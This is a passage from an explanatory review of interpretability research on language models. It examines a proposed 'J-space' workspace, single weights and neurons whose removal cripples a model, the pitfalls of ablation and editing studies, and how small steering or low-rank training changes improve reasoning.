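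The autoencoder features come closer to an answer, because the autoencoder learned them by reconstructing activations, without regard to their effect on the model's words. Grouping the features by their J-lens scores does use the lens, but the groups depend on how sharply the scores peak, not on how large they are. In the early part of the middle layers, the features with the most sharply peaked scores had a higher gain than the J-lens directions themselves. If the high gain came only from choosing directions with the lens, features that merely resemble those directions should have had a lower gain.

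Gurnee and colleagues suggest instead that these features lie closer to the real workspace directions, since the lens can only describe things in single tokens. That is plausible, but the grouping may also select for large effects indirectly, because a feature whose scores peak sharply on a few words probably has a fairly large effect on them.

The low gain in the early layers also counts against the objection. The researchers selected the J-lens directions there by the same method, so if selection alone produced strong connections, those directions should have high gain too. But the lens may work badly in the early layers, and a poor estimate of which directions affect the model's words wouldn't reliably find strongly connected ones.

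A better control would use directions that affect the final activation as much as the J-lens directions do but don't correspond to particular words. If their gain were also about 10, strong connections would be a feature of influential directions in general. Researchers could also find the directions with the highest gain from the weights, without using the lens, and then check whether deleting them impairs two-hop reasoning.

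Nanda, who confirmed the paper's core claims on Qwen, is similarly cautious about its account of the J-space's structure. He finds most of the evidence plausible but suspects some of it has other explanations or won't hold for other models. He doesn't list the connection measurements among the repeated experiments.

### Modules and the way in

In its full sense, the workspace claim also requires separate modules for the workspace to connect. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space is divided into clearly separate modules with specific functions. Sentiment classification survives the loss of the J-space, but this doesn't show that it has its own module, because its circuits might overlap almost completely with those for grammar.

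Without modules, it is also unclear what a global broadcast would be. In the theory's traditional version, even a computation that the workspace doesn't affect directly takes place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may consist of many circuits that differ widely in complexity and in how closely they work together. Some would read J-space content, and others would neither read it nor belong to any larger system that does. They don't object to the name "global workspace", but they think a workspace of this kind might not coordinate the rest of the model as the theory's workspace does.

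Nobody has yet explained how content enters the J-space. For example, a line's length appears there when someone asks Claude for it, but not while Claude is continuing a text. Gurnee and colleagues think something like attentional selection is responsible for the difference, but they haven't identified the mechanism. Nanda was surprised that telling a model to think about a concept makes the concept more prominent in the J-space, and he has no good explanation for it. He adds that the J-lens finds the variables a model stores and was never likely to reveal much about how the model computes them.

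The lack of an explanation for how concepts enter the stream affects the evidence that there is one, because competition for entry would be one of the best signs that the representations form a unit. The lens shows few strong concepts at a time, but this could be because they compete for limited room or because each enters only when its own circuit detects a need for it. Butlin and colleagues expect that an explanation of entry would add to the current picture of limited capacity and might change it.

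Researchers could start by searching the weights for neurons and heads whose output patterns match the J-lens direction for "forty", since these are candidates for writing the line length into the J-space. They could then check which of these become active only when the prompt asks for the count, and trace what those components read. A component that responded to the request and the count together would be a good candidate for controlling what enters the J-space. If the same components also controlled whether the language of a passage or the tense of a verb entered it, that would be evidence of the shared control that a stream requires.

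## Removing neurons, attention heads, layers and single weights

The J-space shares its neurons with everything else a model computes, so researchers can't remove it on its own. They can remove neurons, attention heads, whole layers and single weights, and see which abilities disappear. If a few of these parts held a model's capacity to reason, removing them should leave the model able to write fluently but unable to solve problems with hidden steps. In the most striking result, however, changing one weight leaves a model unable to do almost anything.

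### One weight in about seven billion

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight, which they call a super weight, to zero in Llama-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and its perplexity on web text rose from about 7 to 764. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions of the next token are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Removing 7,000 other very large weights instead, including some larger than the super weight, only lowered average accuracy to 69.2%.

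Accuracy fell by different amounts on the seven tests. On LAMBADA, which requires the model to produce the last word of a passage, it dropped from 73.5% to 0.5%. On ARC-Easy, a set of science questions with four options, it dropped from 75.3% to 39.6%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. The J-space deletion left a similar gap between producing answers and choosing them, so the gap alone can't show that a deletion has removed reasoning.

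The super weight sits in an early MLP block, in the table W₂ that turns the neurons' values into additions to the residual stream. It connects one neuron to one of the stream's 4,096 numbers. The neuron's value is already large, and multiplying it by the weight makes it enormous. The residual stream carries this huge number to later layers, and its size and position stay the same whatever the prompt. Removing the super weight shrinks this number by 75% and shifts the model's predictions towards punctuation and very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Apple, where the researchers did the work, describes the huge number as biasing the model away from such common words.

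Because this number is the same for every prompt, it can't represent "spider" during one question and "France" during another, so it can't be where the model keeps a hidden step. The later layers seem to rely on it as a fixed reference. To measure how much of the damage comes from losing this number, Yu and colleagues removed the weight and then restored the number by hand where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss presumably comes from losing the smaller changes that the weight makes at other token positions.

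### How common such weak points are

Weak points of this kind are common, but the results depend on how researchers look for them. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added random noise to a model's input, ranked its internal values by how much they changed, and set the top-ranked ones to zero one after another until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, zeroing three values was enough in several, while it took 28 in one model with 32 billion weights.

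They call these values neurons and count more than 1.1 billion of them in the largest model. A model of that size has only a few million MLP neurons in the sense used so far, so their count must include many other internal values. Most of the critical values are in the outputs of W₂, where the super weight's huge number also appears.

Researchers removed up to three critical values from a model with 70 billion weights and asked it for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one value removed and 46% with two. With all three removed, the probability fell to 0.0005%, and 30,697 other tokens ranked above "Paris".

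Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the original experiment on five models, removing the weights at the published positions, and perplexity rose enormously in all five. They then removed the two largest weights from the same kind of table in five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that not all models have super weights, but it seems more likely that, as they also suggest, size alone doesn't identify one. Two of the unaffected models were the 1- and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2, and Qin and colleagues disabled the instruction-trained versions of both by removing four values.

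Some newer models replace each MLP block with many smaller networks called experts, only a few of which run for each token. According to *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, removing three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B causes it to produce repetitive and uninformative text.

### Why a necessary part need not hold the ability

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some transistors stopped all three games, removing others had no effect, and removing a few stopped only one game. Each of those few helps with a simple operation such as addition, and one game fails without it only because that game's code happens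 to need the operation at a critical point. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong were responsible for that game.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, retells a similar story about radios. A biologist removes one transistor from each of a hundred radios and finds that some of them buzz. The biologist can say that the transistor is necessary for a normal sound, but still doesn't know how a radio works, which an engineer would try to learn by tracing the circuit.

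The radio story fits the super weight well, since the rest of the network depends on that weight whatever the topic. The microprocessor example is a reason to be cautious about subtler results, because it shows that a part may do something quite general even if losing it ruins only one task.

Subramanian and colleagues' training experiments support this reading of super weights. They trained OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy, changing only a chosen set of weights. Training 100 to 8,192 weights that they classed as super weights lowered accuracy from 61% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights from the same tables raised accuracy to 64%, although they ran this control only once. Yu and colleagues found only two super weights in this model, so most of the weights in the trained sets are merely large. The result still suggests that the network depends on these weights staying as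 they are and can't store new skills in them.

The table compares the observed effects of removing a super weight with the effects we would expect from removing a part that specifically serves multi-step reasoning.

| | Super weight lost (observed or implied) | Reasoning part lost (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Gibberish | Fluent |
| Simple questions | Mostly wrong | Mostly right |
| Two-hop questions | Wrong, like most other things | Wrong, though the model can do each step alone |
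| Typical errors | Common words and punctuation | Plausible answers that ignore the hidden step |
| The part's output | The same for every prompt | Different for different hidden steps |
| Effect of copying that output from another prompt | None | The answer changes to fit the other prompt |

Most of the results in the right-hand column come from deleting the J-space, which removes directions rather than physical parts of the network. This section covers whether removing any set of neurons, heads or layers produces the same pattern.

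### Units for language and units for reasoning

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the brain. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. A unit is one number of the residual stream after one layer, so a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation has 131,072 units. When they set the top 1% to zero and asked Mistral-7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they instead set the same number of randomly chosen units to zero, it wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Setting only the top 0.125% to zero clearly lowered the ten models' average scores on three language benchmarks.

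Their search for reasoning units was much less successful. They selected units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, removed the top 1%, and tested the models on mathematics problems of five difficulty levels. If these units were responsible for harder reasoning, removing them should have lowered scores most on the hardest problems. This happened clearly in only three of ten models. Removing units for reasoning about other people's beliefs impaired that ability in four of the ten. None of the models had more than 13 billion weights, and the researchers used only one benchmark for each ability, so specialised units may exist in larger models or show up on other tests.

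Two of the tasks that suffered most from the loss of language units were sentiment classification and judging whether a sentence is acceptable English, both of which survived the J-space deletion. Together, these results don't establish a double dissociation. The experiments used different models, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails every task posed in words, which would include two-hop questions.

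*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, the source of the earlier rubber-band example, is stronger evidence for specialisation. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave every MLP neuron a score:

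score = (value on one prompt − value on the other) × sensitivity of the answer to the neuron

If a neuron's value is 2.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on the other, and each unit of its output raises the right answer's lead by 0.4, its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same value on both prompts scores zero, even if the model depends on it. The method therefore ignores constant parts, such as the super weight's huge number, and finds neurons that carry information about the question.

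For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of neurons, roughly two thousand in a model with two million. Tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the values of one task's top neurons with their values on the other prompt of each pair and measured accuracy on a different task.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Accuracy loss on other tasks in that domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
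|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The neurons for the four domains lie mostly in the same middle-to-late layers, so the specialisation doesn't divide the network into separate regions. GPT-2, a small, older model that can't do the reasoning tasks, had only a broad split between language and everything else. This suggests that the finer divisions appear along with the reasoning abilities.

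The 46-task experiment found that language neurons had little effect on reasoning, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues' models lost all their abilities when their language units were removed. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues set 1% of the residual stream's numbers to zero, which disrupts the input to every later layer. The 46-task experiment changed 0.1% of the MLP neurons, and its language tasks tested fine points of grammar, such as whether "men" or "man" should follow "these". It therefore found neurons that help to get the grammar right, but not all the neurons needed to understand a sentence. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues also found units for 67 specific grammatical phenomena in seven open models, and different kinds of agreement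 shared units.

The 46-task results show specialisation, but not that a domain's ability lies entirely in 0.1% of the neurons, because replacing those neurons usually lowered accuracy without destroying the ability. The domains also share some neurons, and their 3.0% overlap is at least thirty times what chance would produce, since two random sets of this size would share 0.1% of their neurons or less.

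The results also count against a single set of general "reasoning neurons". If one existed and the method could find it, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons should have badly damaged physical and social reasoning too. We would expect this pattern if a workspace connected specialised neurons through shared directions, but also if each kind of reasoning had its own route, the possibility that Butlin and colleagues raised about the J-space. Many of the 46 tasks may need no hidden step, in which case they would provide little evidence about either explanation.

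### Heads that matter in combination

Some parts may be useful only together. Imagine that a lamp is on when two switches are in the same position and off otherwise. Knowing the position of one switch tells you nothing about the lamp, but knowing both tells you everything. Information theorists call this kind of information synergistic. If each switch instead showed directly whether the lamp was on, the information would be redundant. In general, what two sources A and B tell us about something splits into four parts:

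total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Losing sight of one switch costs us everything in the synergistic case and nothing in the redundant one.

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied this idea to attention heads. They had models write 100-token responses to several kinds of prompt and recorded the length of each head's output vector at every token. They used these lengths to estimate the synergy and redundancy of every pair of heads, then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic and heads in the early and late layers mostly redundant. They found the same pattern among the experts of a DeepSeek model. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training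 and emerged gradually.

They then added noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, which lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark more than adding noise to a random quarter did. Adding noise to the most redundant quarter lowered it least. They also trained a small model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, letting only half of its heads change. Scores were higher when they chose the more synergistic half than when they chose the redundant half or a random one. When they trained the model to imitate worked solutions instead, the choice made no significant difference.

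This is evidence that the middle layers matter for mathematics, but a quarter or half of the heads is a large part of the network, so the "core" isn't small. The ranking also correlates with depth, so it's hard to tell whether synergy or depth explains the damage. Comparing heads with high and low synergy within the same layers would help.

The measurement is also coarse, because the length of a head's output doesn't show which concept the head is writing, and the analysis left out the MLP blocks. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the results as showing that synergistic information collapses under targeted disturbance while redundant codes degrade gradually. It notes that the method uses pairs because a full decomposition over all units is intractable. The method could therefore miss information that only three or more heads hold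 jointly.

### Layers a model can do without

Models often still work after some of their middle layers are removed, which is surprising if those layers do the most important work. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reported that several open models could lose up to half of their layers, mostly deeper ones, with little loss on question-answering tests. This is possible because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the layer after a removed one still receives an activation of the usual form.

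The experiment included a short round of further training to repair the damage, so it is hard to know whether the removed layers had been doing little or the remaining ones learned to compensate for their removal.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that middle layers look dispensable in pruning studies because the tests require little integration of information. The J-space deletion gives this some support, since it spared exam scores but not two-hop reasoning. A model could lose many layers and keep its exam score but lose the ability to reason without writing out the steps. Pruning studies would be more informative if they also reported two-hop accuracy, or accuracy on mathematics without written steps.

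Models differ in how many layers they can spare. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) summarises how a model's residual stream builds up over its layers as a single number, then divides that by the number of layers. Among eight models, those with a lower ratio could skip more layers before perplexity rose substantially. But the same measure was worse than a simpler one at choosing which layers to skip, so knowing how many layers a model can spare doesn't tell us which ones are unimportant. Eight models are also too few to rely on the correlation.

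### How compensation hides a part's role

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer, another layer changed its output and made up for part of the loss. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, encourages this kind of backup. These models were trained without dropout, so the compensation must have arisen in some other way.

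The researchers also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of whichever token the model currently favours, which can make it look as if other parts of the network back up a removed layer. Suppose layer 20 adds 3 to the score of "Paris", the other layers add 4, and a late block then halves the total, giving 3.5. Without layer 20, the late block halves 4 instead, and the final score is 2. The score drops by 1.5, only half of what layer 20 added, although no other part has taken over its job.

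*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that when a single attention head is removed, the model usually compensates only partly, and the amount varies between prompts. It attributed part of this compensation to the rescaling that a model applies before its last step. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what remains.

Removing parts one at a time can give misleading results because other parts can compensate. If two heads can each supply "France" to later layers, removing either one changes nothing, so a researcher would judge both unimportant, even though removing both would lose the answer. If the model instead needs both heads to work out "France", removing either one loses the whole answer, so the two heads appear to account for 200% of the ability. The 70-billion-weight model shows how badly single removals can underestimate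 importance. It still answered "Paris" after losing two critical values, and the importance of the group became clear only when it lost a third.

Researchers can reduce the problem by removing parts in groups. They can also measure a part's direct contribution by removing it while holding the later layers at their values from an undisturbed run, so that those layers can't react. Comparing this direct contribution with the loss when the later layers can react shows how much those layers compensated. Without such a check, a small loss is weak evidence that a part does little. This applies to the small change in next tokens after researchers removed the broadcast heads.

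### Where a fact is and where an edit works best

Researchers also test whether a component holds something by changing it and seeing whether the model's answer changes. They have often located facts this way. For example, they add noise to the name "Michael Jordan" so that the model no longer answers "basketball", then restore the original activation at one layer and check whether the answer returns. If it does, that layer looks like where the model recalls the fact. They might then edit the layer's MLP weights so that the model says "baseball", and treat a successful edit as confirmation.

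*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the strength of a layer's result in the restoration test barely predicted how well editing that layer would work. Edits elsewhere in the network could succeed just as well or better. The paper notes that a successful edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary for the change or the best one to edit.

The residual stream again explains how this can happen. If layer 15 adds 4 units of "basketball" at the position of "Jordan", an edit to layer 25 can make that layer subtract those 4 units and add 4 units of "baseball". Later layers then read "baseball", even though the original fact is still stored in layer 15 and was never in layer 25.

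A successful edit therefore shows that a researcher can control the answer from that point, not that the model stores the knowledge there. The swaps in the J-space experiments have the same limit, but it matters less for them because Gurnee and colleagues claim that intermediate results pass through the J-space on their way to later steps. Controlling the answer by changing those results is direct evidence for that claim, but not evidence about where the model stores its knowledge of spiders or how it works out that the question is about one.

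## Small training changes that improve reasoning

An edit that changes a model's answer doesn't show where the model keeps the knowledge behind it, and a training change that improves a model's reasoning doesn't show where that ability is located. To build a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, companies first train a network to predict ordinary text, which produces a base model, and then train it further on problems. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts each problem, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

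Several groups have obtained much of the improvement from this later training by changing very few parameters. One interpretation, the storage reading, is that the reasoning ability lies in the small part that changed. Another, the switch reading, is that the change turns on abilities already stored across the base model's weights.

### One added vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all the weights of four open models and trained only a steering vector for each layer, a list of numbers that the model adds to the residual stream at every token position, whatever the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so they trained 131,072 numbers, equal to about 0.0016% of the model's weight count. They trained the vectors with RL, rewarding each correct final answer.

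The table shows accuracy on 500 competition problems from a benchmark called MATH.

| Model | Before training | Steering vectors trained | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, the vectors came within 7 points of full training for all four models.

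A steering vector can change which neurons respond, even though it is the same for every problem and so can't contain the answer to any of them. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is −2 at some step of a problem, so the neuron outputs zero. If the vector adds 3 to that sum, the sum becomes 1 and the neuron becomes active. At another step, where the sum is −5, the neuron still outputs zero with the vector added. The vector's effect therefore depends on the problem, and the model's original weights still do the computation.

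Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL amplifies skills the base model already has. But this conclusion depends on their assumption that a steering vector can only amplify existing features, so the table doesn't independently confirm it.

The near-zero starting scores also exaggerate the gains. The reward counted an answer only if the model put it in a particular box format, which untrained models rarely do. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested some of the same models with different prompts and grading. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 51.9% on GSM8K, compared with 0.6% in Sinii and colleagues' tests. Untrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.3% on MATH, more than the 27.4% that Sinii and colleagues got after training all its weights. Much of what the vectors taught may therefore have been how to present an answer.

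A later analysis of such vectors, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this. It found that the last layer's vector acts mostly on the first token of the response, where it favours words such as "To" and "Step". A response that opens with "Step" is likely to continue as a worked solution, so this vector may have roughly the same effect as an instruction to work step by step. The vectors also transferred to other models in the same family.

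### One pair of patterns per weight table

A method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes a more flexible small change. In its smallest form, rank 1, it leaves a weight table W as it is and trains two patterns, a and b. The output for an input x becomes

xW + (x · a) b

The addition measures how much of pattern a is in the input and adds that much of pattern b, much like a neuron without a threshold. The two patterns together have 8,192 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights.

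Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, added a pair of vectors to each of 448 weight tables in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, seven in each of its 64 layers. They trained the pairs on 1,000 problems with solutions written by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

| Test | Before training | Rank-1 change | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
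| MATH | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The rank-1 change recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full training. The 73% figure is imprecise because it comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 7 of them before training, 15 with the rank-1 change and 18 after full training.

This change is small but spread over the whole network. Removing all the additions to attention tables lowered the scores but left the model better than before training. Removing all the additions to MLP tables made it worse than before training on one of the three tests. The researchers also added the learned patterns directly to activations, but they saw clear effects only at more than 50 times the normal size and call those results inconclusive. The experiment therefore didn't isolate a "reasoning direction".

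The change has less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model, but 0.03% of 32 billion is nearly 10 million, about the number of tokens in the training set. That leaves room for the model to learn something new.

Ordinary RL, which may change every weight, also seems to rely heavily on a few patterns. Any change to a weight table is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which researchers can sort by size. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a model updated with only the largest piece, scaled up to the size of the whole change, reasons almost as well as the fully trained model.

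*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) found a drawback to concentrated changes. It split the change to a model's output weights into pieces and measured the largest piece's share of the total squared size. If the pieces had sizes 3, 1 and 1, for example, the share would be 9/11, or 82%. Models trained with RL that mainly suppressed failed attempts learned quickly at first, but nearly all of the change was in one piece. Their reward later declined, their answers became less varied, and they did worse on competition problems unlike those they had trained on.

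### What would tell the two readings apart

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues for a strong version of the switch reading. It reports that training on 1,000 examples brought a model to the level of OpenAI's o1-preview, and explains this by saying that the base model could already reason and only had to learn to write its reasoning out. It also claims that no amount of later training can bring out a capability the base model never acquired. Quick learning from few examples suggests that most of a skill was already present, but it doesn't show that longer training on more problems could never add a new one.

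The two interpretations predict different results for a model that lacks the underlying skills. If the small change contains the reasoning ability, making the same change to such a model should enable it to reason. If the change only activates skills a model already has, this model should improve very little.

The closest evidence is in the steering results. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are the same size, but the developer trained the second one further on mathematical text. After the same steering procedure, they scored 51.4% and 65.3% on MATH, while Llama-3.1-8B, with about five times as many weights, scored 22.1%. How far the vectors could raise a score depended heavily on the base model, as the switch reading predicts. This evidence is weak because the training settings may have suited Llama badly, each model learned its own vectors, and none of the models lacked mathematical skill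 altogether.

A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of a network from scratch, one on text with the mathematics removed, and then give both the same rank-1 training. Researchers should also check how much a model can learn through a rank-1 change when it has no prior ability, for example by training it on an invented number system. If the model learned that as easily as it learned to solve competition problems, the success of small changes would no longer be evidence that the model already had the ability.

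*Label-free steering* (2026) trains one vector per layer with a reward based entirely on the model's own attempts at unlabelled problems. Any gain would be hard to explain as new knowledge, since nobody tells the model which answers are right.

### Knowing how and knowing when

Venhoff and colleagues separated two things a reasoning model might learn: how to carry out a step, such as checking a result, and when to take it. They compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models.

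1. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in each reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories.
2. For each category, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model would write next.
3. They ran both models on the same text and let the base model write. Where the two disagreed about the next token, they used the reasoning model's activation to choose a category and added its vector to the base model.

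They scored this hybrid by the share of the gap it closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

For the 32-billion-weight model trained with RL, accuracy on MATH was 61.1% for the base model, 81.8% for the hybrid and 95.8% for the reasoning model. The hybrid closed 20.7 points of the 34.7-point gap between the base and reasoning models, or 60%. Across three tests, this share averaged about 76% for the four models trained with RL and 11% for the four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new kinds of step.

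Control experiments show that the vectors matter. In two of the RL pairs, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

However, the hybrid includes a complete reasoning model that reads every token and decides when to intervene, so it is more than a base model with a small change. The reasoning model could in principle pass answers to the base model, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that it can't, because they steered only about 5–12% of tokens in the RL pairs. A choice among 15 categories carries up to 3.9 bits, so 30 steered tokens in a 300-token solution could carry about 117 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. The base model probably couldn't decode such a message, because nobody trained it to.

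The 76% average also combines different results for small and large models. On the two sets of MATH problems, recovery was 83–107% for the two smaller RL-trained models but 49–60% for the two larger ones. RL may have taught the larger models something that a few vectors couldn't reproduce.

Low recovery in distilled models is equally hard to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may fit those models badly. The rank-1 experiment with R1's solutions was also a form of distillation, and there a small change recovered most of the gain. However, that experiment started from a model that had already had some further training, and its additions could respond to the input in every layer. The 11% recovery therefore shows that a few vectors at one layer couldn't reproduce what distillation taught, but not that the skills were new.

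Another experiment suggests that training can attach new behaviour to an existing direction. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They ran the base model Llama-3.1-8B on solutions written by its distilled version. They averaged the base model's activations at positions shortly before backtracking began, then subtracted its average activation over the solutions.

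Adding the resulting direction to the distilled model made it write "Wait" and "Hmm" much more often. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, and neither did adding a direction computed from the distilled model. The base model therefore represented something relevant before the training, but only the distilled model used it to backtrack, which fits neither reading neatly. The direction was often present when no backtracking followed, so it is at most part of the mechanism. The study covered only one pair of models.

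*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) described whole chains of thought, rather than single steps, as sequences of switches between a few internal states, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Reasoning models switched between states in more clearly differentiated patterns than their base models did, and transplanting those patterns into base models improved their results on hard problems. The paper calls this a global reorganisation, but the change is global over the course of a solution, and the result doesn't show how many weights it involves.

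### A direction between reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, searched for a direction that separates questions needing reasoning from questions needing recall. They took the activation at the last token of each question and computed

r = average over reasoning questions − average over recall questions

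The experiments covered four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. When GPT-4o had judged that a question needed more reasoning, the activation usually had a larger component along this direction. In three of the four families, the pattern was very similar before and after instruction training, which suggests that the direction forms in the base model.

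They then added r during reasoning questions and subtracted it during recall questions, tuning the strength on separate questions. Adding r raised Gemma 2 9B from 29.2% to 44.7% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark, but the four models gained only 0.8 to 4.1 points on GSM8K. Subtracting r raised Llama 3 8B from 41.1% to 48.3% on the recall part of MMLU-Pro.

These results suggest that r influences how a model approaches a question, not that r stores the ability to reason. A model that gains four points on GSM8K from extra r must get most of its score from something else. r might also partly represent the subject or form of a question, since mathematics problems and trivia differ in many ways besides the reasoning they need.

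Another result is weaker than it looks. The researchers collected 184 questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong and whose amount of r didn't match their GPT-4o score. Correcting the amount of r raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. But accuracy couldn't fall below 0, and a random change would also correct some of the answers. Comparing the result with a random change of equal size would show how much of the 21% is due to r.

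*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that one direction can separate the two kinds of question but asks whether that direction stays the same after reasoning training. The answer matters for a recent RL method that computes the direction once and holds it fixed throughout training. If the direction changes during training, one measured in the base model could misrepresent how the trained model works.

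### Weights that many texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated kinds of ability in a model's weights instead of its activations. They used curvature, which measures how sharply the model's prediction error rises when its weights shift in a given direction. A memorised passage typically depends on a direction that few other texts use. If such a direction has a curvature of 100 for one text and 0 for 999 others, its average is 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 texts has an average of 1. Sorting directions by average curvature therefore puts the widely shared ones first.

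The researchers applied this to MLP weights in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B. They kept the directions with the highest average curvature, which together made up 60% of the total, and removed the rest.

| Kind of task | Accuracy kept, relative to the original model |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
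| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one GSM8K problem, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly found flocks of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added them up to 220 instead of 260. On MMLU-Pro, the edited model's mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score barely changed.

This suggests that logical reasoning relies on weights that serve many purposes, while arithmetic and factual recall rely more on specialised ones. Those shared weights aren't necessarily few, and logical reasoning may have survived because the other 29 layers were intact. In at least one of the logic tasks the model wrote out its steps, so the result is also weak evidence about silent reasoning, which collapses when researchers delete the J-space contents. Merullo and colleagues note that the directions they removed might hold precise machinery for arithmetic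 as well as memorised sums.

Removing the specialised weights could also test whether steering vectors improve GSM8K scores by activating arithmetic already stored in the model. If they do, the removal should eliminate much of the gain. If the vectors hold the ability themselves, most of the gain should remain.

### The J-space before and after post-training

Post-training, the second stage of training, turns a base model into an assistant. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's J-lens readouts before and after post-training. They asked both versions to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In both versions, the concept appeared among the lens's top five words in nearly every trial. A base model can therefore already hold a concept in its J-space while writing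 about something else.

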